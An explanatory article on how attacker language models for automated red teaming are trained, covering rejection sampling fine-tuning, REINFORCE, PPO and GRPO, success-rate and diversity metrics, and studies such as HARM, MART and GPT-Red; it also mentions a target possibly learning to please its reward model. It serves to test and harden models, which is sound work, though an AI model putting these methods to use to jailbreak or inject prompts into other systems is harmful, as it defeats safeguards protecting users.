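# Rejection sampling and policy-gradient reinforcement learning for training red-team attacker models

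## How an attacker model is trained

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find inputs that make it misbehave. The model might give instructions for a crime or produce abusive text. If it reads email and operates software for a user, it might also obey a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. People first did red teaming by hand and still do much of it that way. In automated red teaming, a second language model, the attacker model, writes the adversarial prompts. Developers can train it to write better ones in two main ways. Rejection sampling fine-tuning collects the attacks that worked and trains the attacker to imitate them. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker after each batch of attacks according to their scores.

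### What the attacks are for

The usual reason to automate red-teaming is scale. Exercises with human red-teamers take a long time to design and run, and according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced the company's strongest attacker model, they cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks needed to train a robust model. A model trained on a limited, fixed set of attacks quickly overfits to the patterns in it and stays vulnerable to an adversary who changes tactics, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the same attacker. A trained attacker can keep adapting to the current version of the target model, the model under test.

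Some of the attacks lead directly to repairs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update that the company shipped in late 2025 for the browsing agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, after a trained attacker found a new class of prompt injections. The update combined a retrained model with stronger surrounding safeguards. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind study that set up the method, also lists blocking certain phrases, deleting offensive passages from the training data and adding an example of good behaviour to the model's standing instructions as possible repairs.

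Developers also use attackers as a repeatable test for new models. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against successive OpenAI models in scenarios taken from a prompt-injection contest, and its success rate fell over time, to below 4 percent for GPT-5.6.

The third use is safety training, in which the developers mix the attacks into the target's own training and reward it for resisting them. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a family of attacks that worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that they work less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6. A developer who trains and tests with the same attacker has to keep the training attacks separate from the test attacks. For one of their tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a pool of attacks and held back the stronger half.

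### The loop

The attacker receives a goal, often a harmful behaviour from a public benchmark, and writes a prompt meant to elicit that behaviour from the target model. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a simple rule, scores the target's response. A training algorithm then uses the score to update the attacker's weights so that prompts like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the process repeats with the updated attacker.

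In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), for example, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals for each update, and a classifier scored every answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. One run of 24 updates used 36,864 attacks.

Other judges return finer scores. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write a marking rubric for each goal and another to apply it. The best-performing scheme gave 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a well-formed attack that failed and −0.2 for output from which no attack could be extracted.

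The attacker and target can also exchange more than one prompt and one answer. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026), the attacker holds a conversation with the target and sees each reply before writing its next message. The judge scores every turn separately, and the conversation stops early if a score passes 0.9. GPT-Red can test drafts on the target before it submits a final attack, and only the final attack earns a reward. Automatic checks reject submissions that break the scenario's rules, for example by editing a file that a real adversary could not reach, and rejected submissions earn nothing.

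The target model stays frozen in the simplest setup, but in co-training it learns too. In Tava's experiment, the target trained on successful attacks after every second attacker update.

Perez and colleagues designed the training loop to work without access to the target's weights. An attacker can therefore learn against a model that it can reach only by sending prompts. The drawback is that the feedback on a whole prompt may be a single number, with no indication of which words affected it.

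### The objective, and two sources of chance

Training tries to maximise the expected score. Write g for a goal drawn from a collection D, x for the prompt, y for the target's answer and r(x, y) for the judge's score, which may also depend on the goal. The attacker with weights θ defines a probability distribution πθ over prompts, and the target defines a distribution T over answers. The objective is

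J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], where g ~ D, x ~ πθ(· | g) and y ~ T(· | x).

With a score of 0 or 1, J is the probability that a freshly written attack succeeds.

Apart from the choice of goal, this average has two sources of randomness. The attacker samples its prompt. The target also samples its answer, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Each prompt x has a success probability s(x), which is its average score over the answers the target might give. J is then the average of s(x) over the attacker's prompts, and a single trial of x is a coin toss with bias s(x).

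The second kind of chance is considerable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial answer, compliance) on different tries. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word, 5 to 12 percent still received different verdicts, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. These were plain requests rather than trained attacks, but requests that met with more compliance were also less stable, so attacks that work some of the time may well vary more than Larsen's averages.

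Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, estimated s(x) by repeating each of 384 attacks 50 times. Many attacks had estimates near zero, and a smaller group succeeded often. Trying each attack once and averaging the results over all 384 estimates the same average success rate as repeating each attack 50 times. A single trial per attack is therefore good enough for rating an attacker as a whole, but not for rating one prompt, because a prompt that worked on its only trial might work 5 percent of the time or 95 percent.

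### Two ways to learn from the score

Rejection sampling fine-tuning separates the search for attacks from the learning. The developers sample a large pool of attacks from the attacker, run them all against the target and discard those that the judge marks as failures. They then train the attacker on the remaining attacks with ordinary supervised learning, which makes it more likely to produce each of those texts. The discarded attacks affect the attacker only by being absent from the training set. The trained attacker can then write the next pool, and the developers can repeat the cycle as often as they like. Padmakumar and colleagues call generating many attacks and filtering them the simplest way to find successful ones, and rejection sampling fine-tuning adds a training step.

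Policy-gradient methods use every attack in a batch to update the attacker's weights, and each attack's effect depends on its score. Most versions compare the score with an average or predicted score, then make attacks that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. Failed attacks therefore also contribute to the update, provided that another attack in the comparison did better. The current attacker generates each new batch, and over many updates it can move far from its starting model. Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty, which grows as the attacker's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. The common variants are REINFORCE, A2C, PPO and GRPO, and Tava, Padmakumar and Bullwinkel all train their attackers with GRPO.

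### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that elicit an answer the judge scores as harmful, so the judge's errors affect it directly. ASR@k is the share of goals for which at least one of k attacks succeeds. Both are called "attack success rate" in the literature, sometimes within one paper. In Wallace and colleagues' paper, one chart shows the share of cases with at least one success, and another shows an average over attempts.

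If each attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 1 percent and k at 392, that chance is 98 percent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) take the number 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which try to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The newer method had 392 sampled answers per request and the older one had a single answer, so their reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent are weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once.

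The formula applies to one goal at a time. If half the goals have q = 0.2 and the other half have q = 0, the average is 0.1. For that average, the formula gives 57 percent at k = 8, but the true ASR@8 is 42 percent. An average ASR alone is therefore not enough to calculate ASR@k.

Transfer is how well attacks found on one target work on another. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed the attacks found on each model against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they took as a sign that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses particular to each model. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the term for a slightly different test. They take an attacker trained against GPT-4.1 and measure its success on new goals against three smaller models that were not used in training. This tests whether the attacker's strategies transfer, rather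 than its individual attack texts. An attacker can have high transfer with very little variety, since a single trick that works on every model transfers perfectly.

### Measuring variety

Three kinds of diversity measure are common, and all have flaws. Self-BLEU compares the wording of attacks. It is based on BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short word sequences one text shares with a set of others. Self-BLEU is the mean of the BLEU scores for each attack against all the rest (*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, 2025). A high value means the attacks are repetitive, so some researchers subtract it from 1 to get a diversity score, as in *PersonaTeaming* (2026).

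The mean cosine distance between embeddings is meant to measure how much attacks differ in meaning. An encoder model turns each attack into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the measure is the average over all pairs. Tava compares only attacks on the same goal, because attacks on different goals differ in subject anyway. He uses eight attacks per goal, which gives 28 pairs. He then divides the average by the untrained attacker's average, so a ratio of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread has gone. According to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), distance in this space does not necessarily mean variety in attack style or in the kind of harm.

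The third approach sorts the successful attacks into categories, by type of harm or by technique, and measures how evenly they are spread. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports two measures of this. Normalised Shannon entropy ranges from 0, when every success falls into one category, to 1, when the successes are spread evenly over all of them. The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. A few successes in rare categories barely change it.

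These numbers can distinguish between attackers with the same success rate. Suppose two attackers each send 100 prompts to the same target and succeed 40 times, giving both an ASR of 40 percent. Attacker A has 37 successes in one category of harm and one in each of three others, while attacker B has ten in each of the four. The normalised entropy is 0.25 for A and 1 for B, and the Gini–Simpson index is 0.14 for A and 0.75 for B. If the target needs about ten examples to learn to resist a category, training on A's attacks would teach it to resist only one category, while training on B's would teach it to resist all four.

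### Why success alone is a poor goal

Developers need only one reproducible failure to know that something needs fixing, but safety training needs varied attacks. The objective J does not reward variety. J is an average of s(x), and an average cannot exceed its largest value, so an attacker that always sends its highest-scoring prompt for each goal scores at least as well as any other attacker. A target trained on that attacker's output sees the same attack for each goal repeatedly.

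How much this harms the target is less certain. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's narrowing repertoire may have limited how well the co-trained target withstood unfamiliar attacks. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that models trained on a deliberately varied set of attacks also resisted attacks from other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The attacks in that set were effective as well as varied, so the result does not isolate the contribution of variety. Wallace and colleagues want a varied attacker for a more practical reason, which is that they can use a great deal of computing power to train a target against one attacker, where they would otherwise need many specialised ones.

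## Rejection sampling and fine-tuning

The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it refers to a way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. A statistician draws from an easier distribution and rejects some of the draws so that the rest follow the target distribution. With an attacker model, the easier distribution is whatever the attacker currently writes, and the target distribution is that of successful attacks. Lambert's (2026) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rejection sampling as widely used but poorly documented. It has no canonical implementation, so developers settle many details by experiment.

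### The algorithm

One round has four steps:

1. Sample n attacks for each goal from the attacker, at a temperature high enough that they differ. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common values.
2. Send every attack to the target and score the answers with the judge.
3. Select the attacks to keep.
4. Fine-tune the attacker on the kept attacks by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average of −log πθ(x | g) over the kept pairs of goal and attack.

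Step 3 has two common forms. Developers can keep every attack that passes a score threshold. If the judge returns only 0 or 1, this means keeping every successful attack, as in the supervised arm of the DeepMind study by Perez and colleagues. Or they can keep only the best of the n attacks on each goal, breaking ties at random and dropping any goal on which all n attacks failed.

The choice matters most when some goals are much easier than others. Suppose n is 100, and attacks succeed half the time on goal A and 1 percent of the time on goal B. The threshold keeps about 50 attacks on A and about one on B, so nearly all the fine-tuning is on A, where the attacker needs it least. Best-of-n keeps one attack on A and has a 63 percent chance of keeping one on B. Ranking the attacks on all goals together and keeping the top scorers has the same bias as the threshold. In Lambert's example with five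 prompts and four answers to each, the top five answers overall include two for one prompt and none for another.

Discarding the failures keeps training stable. A loss that rewards the model for making failed texts less likely can keep improving indefinitely while the model deteriorates, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that an objective built only from successes has an upper bound, which prevents this.

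### What one exact round does

Consider a single goal, an unlimited supply of samples and a perfect fit in step 4. Write p0(x) for the probability that the starting attacker writes prompt x, and s(x), as before, for the probability that x succeeds on one trial. The base success rate p is the average of s(x) over p0. By Bayes' rule, the prompts among the successes follow the distribution

p1(x) = p0(x) s(x) / p.

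A perfect fit makes p1 the new attacker. Its success rate is the average of s(x) over p1, which equals E[s²]/p, where E is the average over the starting attacker's prompts. Since E[s²] = p² + Var(s), the new success rate is

p + Var(s)/p.

The variance cannot be negative, so an exact round never makes the attacker worse. The gain depends on how much the prompts differ in their chances of success. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a general version for decisions made in many steps, and shows how small the gain can be using two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Starting from an even mix, one round raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, a hundredth of the available improvement. With enough data, one could identify the better option and always choose it. Filtering shifts the mix only slightly, because the successes contain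 both options in almost equal numbers.

The success rates of attack prompts usually differ far more than that. Suppose 90 percent of the attacker's prompts are weak and succeed 1 percent of the time, and 10 percent are strong and succeed 30 percent of the time. The base success rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 3.9 percent. The variance of s is 0.00757, and dividing it by 0.039 gives a gain of 19.4 percentage points.

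| Exact rounds | Share of strong prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 99.97% | 29.99% |

After one round, 23 percent of the attacker's output still consists of weak prompts, because some weak prompts entered the training set by succeeding by chance on their only trial. Developers can remove most of these from the training set by testing each successful prompt again and keeping only those that succeed twice. The remaining prompts follow p0(x)s(x)²/E[s²], the same distribution that two rounds produce. From a pool of 10,000 attacks, 390 would succeed on the first trial and about 91 of those on the second. The retest takes 390 target queries, far fewer than a second pool would need, but it leaves a smaller training set.

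After k rounds, the success rate is E[s^(k+1)]/E[s^k]. Brun and Sun (2026) derive this formula in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* and prove that the process converges to the best option that the starting model has some chance of producing. Convergence is fast when that option has a much higher success rate than the next best, and slow when the two rates are close. In the example, the maximum success rate is 30 percent, and two rounds nearly reach it.

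### Filtering only reweights

If p0(x) is zero, then p1(x) and the probability of x after every later round are also zero. A language model gives almost every text some probability, but in practice rejection sampling still won't find prompts whose probability is tiny.

The example could also include a prompt that always succeeds but that the attacker writes only once in a million attempts. One exact round can multiply a prompt's probability by at most 1/p, about 26 here, so this prompt would still be very rare after the first round. It would make up most of the output only after ten exact rounds. With a real pool of 10,000 attacks, it has a 1 percent chance of appearing at all in the first round. If it does not appear, an exact fit to the sampled successes gives it a probability of zero.

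Real fine-tuning is less strict than this because neural networks generalise, which the derivation does not cover. Training on one attack also raises the probability of similar texts that nobody sampled, and these may work better or worse than the original. Developers can widen the pool more directly by adding attacks that people or other models wrote.

### How large n should be

The ASR@k formula gives a pool of n attacks on one goal a hit rate of 1 − (1 − p)^n. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt. That experience comes from general language-model training, where a reward model can always pick a best answer from the set. With a 0-or-1 judge and a hard goal, 30 samples may contain nothing worth keeping. The hit rate for 30 samples is 70 percent at a base rate p of 3.9 percent, and 26 percent at a base rate of 1 percent. A 90 percent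 chance of a hit takes 58 attacks at the 3.9 percent rate and 230 at the 1 percent rate.

A larger n also moves the selected attacks further from what the attacker would normally write. The usual measure of this shift is the KL distance, the average over the selected attacks of log(new probability / old probability). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n selection produces a KL distance of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers state as the exact value. This bound grows slowly, from 1.4 at n = 10 to 3.6 at n = 100, and the true distance can be much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, a model has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0, and the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes.

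Much the same is true of attackers with a 0-or-1 judge. Once nearly every pool contains a success, sampling more attacks does not change the distribution of the selected ones, because all successes get the same score. In the two-type example, the distance levels off at about 1.26. With graded scores, a larger n keeps selecting more extreme attacks.

The formula assumes that the developers keep the best attack even if it failed. If they instead drop the goals on which every attack failed, the kept attacks on each goal follow p1 for any n, and the distance is at most log(1/p). A larger n then only increases the number of goals in the training set. Both bounds apply to the kept attacks, and the fine-tuned attacker may be further away if the training overfits.

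### Threshold, duplicates and epochs

When scores are graded, raising the threshold improves selection only up to a point. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. One reliably scored around 0.9, and the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often scored near 0 or near 1. A moderately high threshold picked out the reliable option better than weighting by score did. A very high threshold favoured the erratic options, which occasionally scored close to 1, and average performance fell below its starting level. An attacker trained only on the most extreme scores could likewise learn prompts that produce a terrible answer only very rarely.

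Removing duplicates changes what the attacker learns. If duplicates stay in the training set, a prompt that the attacker wrote and succeeded with 50 times counts 50 times, as the derivation requires. If the developers remove exact copies, each distinct successful prompt counts once. This gives rare attacks more relative weight, but it discards evidence of reliability, because a prompt that worked once in a hundred trials then counts as much as one that worked ninety times. A stricter rule is to keep one sample per goal. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains a web-searching agent, similarly keeps one sample per query after discarding those below a reward threshold. Removing exact copies does not remove paraphrases, so the training set can still contain the same trick in many wordings.

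The number of epochs, or passes through the training set, determines how closely the attacker fits the kept attacks. The fit can be measured by the attacker's loss, summed over all the words of an attack and averaged over all successful attacks the starting model might write. Russo shows that if this average exceeds its lowest possible value by Δ, the attacker's success rate differs from that of an exact round by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 over a whole attack therefore guarantees a result within 10 percentage points, but so small an excess is hard to achieve. Extra passes through a small training set lower the loss on that set but can raise it on other successful attacks, so it makes sense to hold some successes back and stop training when the loss on them stops falling.

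This method also differs from REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, in how many gradient steps it takes on the same data. Russo proves that the first step on freshly sampled successes points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. Later steps on the same data do not, because they continue to move the attacker towards p1, which stays fixed until the developers sample again.

### One round or many

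For a second round, developers can continue training the current attacker or return to the original model and fit it to the newly collected attacks. STaR and ReST-EM, two methods from mathematical reasoning and coding, restart from the original model each time, so only the data carries progress from one round to the next. If the fits were exact, both approaches would lead to the same distribution.

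The exact theory also implies that more rounds never hurt, but experiments contradict this. Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to delete disposable files from a computer without damaging it. In each round they fitted a fresh set of adapter weights on the original model, using successes from up to three recent rounds and 500 fixed rehearsal examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, all three runs stopped between rounds 6 and 8 because the agent no longer produced enough successes to train on. Its average success rate at round 6 was 3.2 percent. They also tested a modified loss that gives less weight to words to which the model assigns low probability and penalises the model for departing from the original. With this loss, the success rate was 61.5 percent at round 6 and 92.3 percent at round 10. Neither modification was enough alone.

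This result comes from one model on one task that did not involve attacks, but it shows that training only on verified successes and restarting from the original model each time can still fail. The data were often better than the agents trained on them. In runs that used only the word weighting, success had fallen to 22.2 percent. When Ng and Dodgson refitted the original model to the stored successes from those runs using the combined loss, success rose to 66.8 percent. Developers whose attacker gets worse after several rounds may therefore be able to keep the attacks they collected and change only how they train on them.

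Even when many rounds go well, the gains shrink, because each round gains Var(s)/p and selection reduces the variance. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) similarly proves that when a generative model is repeatedly retrained on selected samples of its own output, the expected reward rises and its variance goes to zero. Pooling attacks from earlier rounds, as *EvolveSearch* does with its search records, slows this loss of variance.

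### Selecting within a conversation: HARM

When an attack is a conversation, developers must also choose whether to select single messages or whole exchanges. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) selected single messages in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*. To build their system, HARM, they first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on 38,961 conversations in which people had tried to make models misbehave. They applied the loss only to the human side, so the model learned to imitate the red-teamers.

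The researchers then added rejection sampling, which they chose over PPO because reinforcement learning on long conversations is so slow. At each turn, the attacker wrote N candidate messages, the target answered each one, and a reward model scored the answers for safety. The researchers kept the message that drew the least safe answer. They then fine-tuned the attacker on a mix of these records and the human conversations.

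They tested the attacker on Vicuna-7B, Beaver-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, the three models that had supplied the answers. They measured the flipping rate, which is the share of conversations in which the safety score drops by at least a set amount from one answer to the next. The rate rose significantly on all three targets, and most on those that had been hardest to flip, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. In a smaller test on that model with 100 opening questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo was given instructions but no training for the task. It flipped the model more often than the attacker that only imitated people, but less often than the one trained with rejection sampling.

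The flipping rate differs from an attack success rate because a conversation may contain no flip even if the target misbehaves from its first answer or becomes less safe in small steps. The same reward model selected the training messages and measured the result, so some of the gain may come from messages that suit that model. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is hard to compare with other results.

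Choosing the best message at every turn also misses attacks that need preparation. Suppose one opening message draws a slightly unsafe answer and leads to a serious failure in 10 percent of conversations, while another draws a safe answer but sets up a context that leads to a serious failure in 60 percent. Greedy selection keeps the first message and discards the second, so the attacker never learns the better plan.

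Another problem is that the conversation continues from the least safe of N answers, which is partly due to chance in the target's sampling. The attacker therefore learns to write its later messages in unusually favourable contexts, which it will meet less often when it has only one try per turn.

Selecting whole conversations by their outcome solves the preparation problem. *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports an attacker trained this way by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which a larger model, DeepSeek V3, had elicited unsafe answers. But selecting by outcome credits every message in a successful conversation, including useless ones, and still doesn't distinguish success due to a good plan from success due to a lucky reply.

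### Filtering against a moving target: MART

In the derivation, s(x) stays the same from one round to the next, but if the developers also retrain the target, attacks that worked in the last round may no longer work. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) designed *MART* for this situation. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions and used it as the starting point for both the attacker and the target. They also wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts by hand and kept 1,700 for training. The attacker first learned to write a new prompt with the same topic and style as one of these.

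In each round, the attacker received the successful prompts from the round before and wrote new ones like them. The target answered, and two reward models scored the answers, one for safety and the other for helpfulness. A prompt counted as successful if the answer's safety score was below a threshold. The researchers trained the attacker on pairs, with the old successful prompt as the input and the new one as the output. They trained the target on its own answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

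Under this rule, an attack that produced a harmful answer adds to the target's training data only if the target also produces a good answer to the same prompt. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this. In the first round they added answers that the target wrote with a safety instruction in front of the prompt, and in the last round they sampled several answers to each prompt.

The results after each round, as the share of answers that the reward model marked as unsafe, were:

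| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out hand-written prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The target improved on both fixed test sets. Human raters confirmed this but found a smaller effect. On the hand-written prompts, their ratings showed the rate of unsafe answers falling from 17.2 to 8.0 percent, a reduction of about 54 percent, compared with 85 percent by the reward model's scores. The reward model had selected the target's training answers, so the target may have learned to score well with it as well as to be safe.

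The attacker's success rate is harder to interpret. It rose slightly in round 2 against a safer target, which suggests that the attacker had adapted. The later fall could mean that the target had become more resistant, that the attacker had stopped improving, or both. Running each round's attacker against one frozen target would separate these explanations. An attacker that was only given examples in its prompt had the lowest success rate of all the methods tested, which is evidence that training helps. But that attacker was the plain instruction-following model, without the initial training on hand-written pairs, so the comparison does not show how much the repeated filtering contributed.

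Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because only about a tenth of the attacks were succeeding, too few to provide enough training data. They suggested bringing in human red-teamers or other attack methods to go further, and left reinforcement learning to future work.

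## Policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods directly optimize the objective J, the expected score. They estimate which small change to the attacker's weights would raise J fastest, make that change, and sample new attacks from the updated attacker. REINFORCE, published in 1992, is the simplest of these methods, and A2C, PPO and GRPO extend it.

### The REINFORCE gradient

For a single goal, J is the sum of πθ(x)s(x) over all possible prompts x. Only πθ depends on the weights, so the gradient ∇J is the sum of s(x)∇πθ(x). Nobody can add this up over every possible prompt. But ∇πθ(x) equals πθ(x)∇log πθ(x), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the attacks that the attacker actually writes:

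∇J = E[ r ∇log πθ(x) ].

For each sampled attack, the developers compute the direction in weight space that makes its text more likely, multiply that direction by the attack's score, and average the results.

With a score of 0 or 1, failed attacks contribute nothing to this average. A share p of the attacks succeeds, so

∇J = p · E[ ∇log πθ(x) | success ].

The expectation on the right is the gradient for the first step of fine-tuning on the successful attacks, so the two methods start in the same direction. At the same learning rate, the REINFORCE step is p times as long, which makes it about 26 times shorter in the two-type example, where p is 3.9 percent. For a single goal, a higher learning rate makes up the difference.

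### Baselines

In plain REINFORCE, a failed attack loses probability only because other attacks gain it. Most implementations subtract a baseline b from every score r and call the difference the advantage. If b is the attacker's success rate p, a success has an advantage of 1 − p and a failure has −p, so the update directly lowers the probability of failed attacks.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The subtracted term is b times the average of ∇log πθ(x), which equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The benefit of the baseline is a less noisy estimate, and the size of that benefit depends on the success rate. In the two-type example, subtracting 0.039 reduces the variance of a single-attack estimate by only about 7 percent. When 90 percent of attacks succeed, plain REINFORCE pushes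 nearly every attack up by the same amount, and failures contribute nothing directly to the update. With a baseline of 0.9, each success gets a weight of +0.1 and each failure −0.9.

Because the target's answers are partly random, the update also lowers the probability of some good attacks. A strong prompt in the example fails 70 percent of the time, and its advantage is then −0.039. When it succeeds, its advantage is +0.961. Its average advantage is +0.261, compared with −0.029 for a weak prompt.

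The baseline can be the average score over the batch or, in a variant Lambert describes called RLOO, the average score of the other attacks on the same goal. A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns its baseline by training a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from the text written so far. Perez and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning attackers with A2C.

### PPO: reusing a batch

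The REINFORCE formula holds only for attacks sampled from the current attacker. Strictly, then, each batch is good for one gradient step, which is wasteful when every attack costs a target query and a verdict from the judge. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) takes several steps on each batch and corrects for the mismatch. For each token, or word piece, it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current attacker and its probability under the attacker that wrote the batch. It then maximises

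min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ),

where A is the advantage and clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a successful attack had a probability of 10 percent when it was sampled. Once training raises this to 12 percent, the objective stops rewarding further increases. For a token in a failed attack with the same starting probability, it stops rewarding decreases below 8 percent. This removes most of the danger of training on failures, because driving a failed text's probability towards zero no longer improves the objective. Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1.

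The clipping limit applies to each token separately, so a whole attack's probability can rise by much more than the limit, while a rare token can take many batches to become likely. If all 50 tokens of an attack became 1.2 times as likely, the attack would become about 9,100 times as likely, whereas an exact round of filtering in the two-type example could multiply its probability by at most 26. Real increases are far smaller than 9,100-fold, because a token that already has a probability of 90 percent has little room to rise. But if an attack depends on one token with a probability of 0.1 percent, raising that token to 50 percent takes about 34 batches at the limit. Lambert notes that clipping can keep a model from learning rare but important tokens. A token's ratio can also move outside the clipping range because of updates aimed at other tokens.

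PPO normally trains a value model too, which plays the same role as the critic in A2C. Its predictions let the algorithm give different tokens different advantages. If the predicted score jumps after a particular phrase, that phrase gets most of the credit. The value model is usually another copy of the language model, so it takes up memory. According to Lambert, there are no established best practices for training one.

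### GRPO: comparing attacks on the same goal

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use a value model. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each attack's advantage is the difference between its score and the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in an attack gets the same advantage.

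*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) gives the full loss for an attacker that writes attacks in groups of 16. Suppose two of the 16 attacks succeed. The mean score is 2/16 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. Each success has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. The advantages always add up to zero, so the total weight on making the two successes more likely equals the total weight on making the 14 failures less likely.

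| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A group in which every attack fails teaches the attacker nothing, which is a serious problem on hard goals.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes lone successes count for more. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step because the division gives extra weight to goals on which nearly all attacks succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert points out that omitting it also reduces the weight on the hardest goals, where a single success may be the most useful result in the batch.

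Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what these choices do when there are many goals. With 0-or-1 scores, REINFORCE raises the average success probability, while filtering with equal weight for every goal raises the average of its logarithm. GRPO raises roughly the average arcsine of its square root. The difference shows up in how much each goal's successes count. Take goal A with a 50 percent success rate and goal B with 1 percent:

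- REINFORCE weights the fine-tuning gradients of A and B 50 to 1. Filtering that pools every success does the same.
- GRPO weights them 10 to 1 if the groups are very large. With groups of 16, the ratio is about 26 to 1, because 85 percent of the groups on goal B contain no success.
- Filtering with equal weight per goal weights them 1 to 1, provided that each pool contains a success.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these over the plain success probability. A flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under all of them. But an attacker with a limited training budget will not reach that optimum, so the weighting determines which goals improve first.

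The original GRPO loss divides each attack's contribution by its number of tokens, so the penalty per token shrinks as a failed attack gets longer. Tava instead divides by a constant, the maximum length of 300 tokens, which gives every token the same weight.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

None of these methods keeps the attacker near its starting point in the long run. PPO's clipping limits the change per batch, but the limit moves with the attacker. A KL penalty compares the attacker with the starting model p0 throughout training. The objective becomes

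E[ s(x) ] − β E[ log( πθ(x)/p0(x) ) ],

where both averages are over the attacker's own prompts. The second average is the KL distance from the starting model, and β sets its price.

This objective has an exact solution. Define

p\*(x) = p0(x) exp(s(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(x) = β log(p\*(x)/p0(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for s(x) turns the objective into

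β log Z − β E[ log( πθ(x)/p\*(x) ) ].

The first term does not depend on the attacker. The remaining expectation is the KL distance between the attacker and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The optimal attacker is therefore p\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

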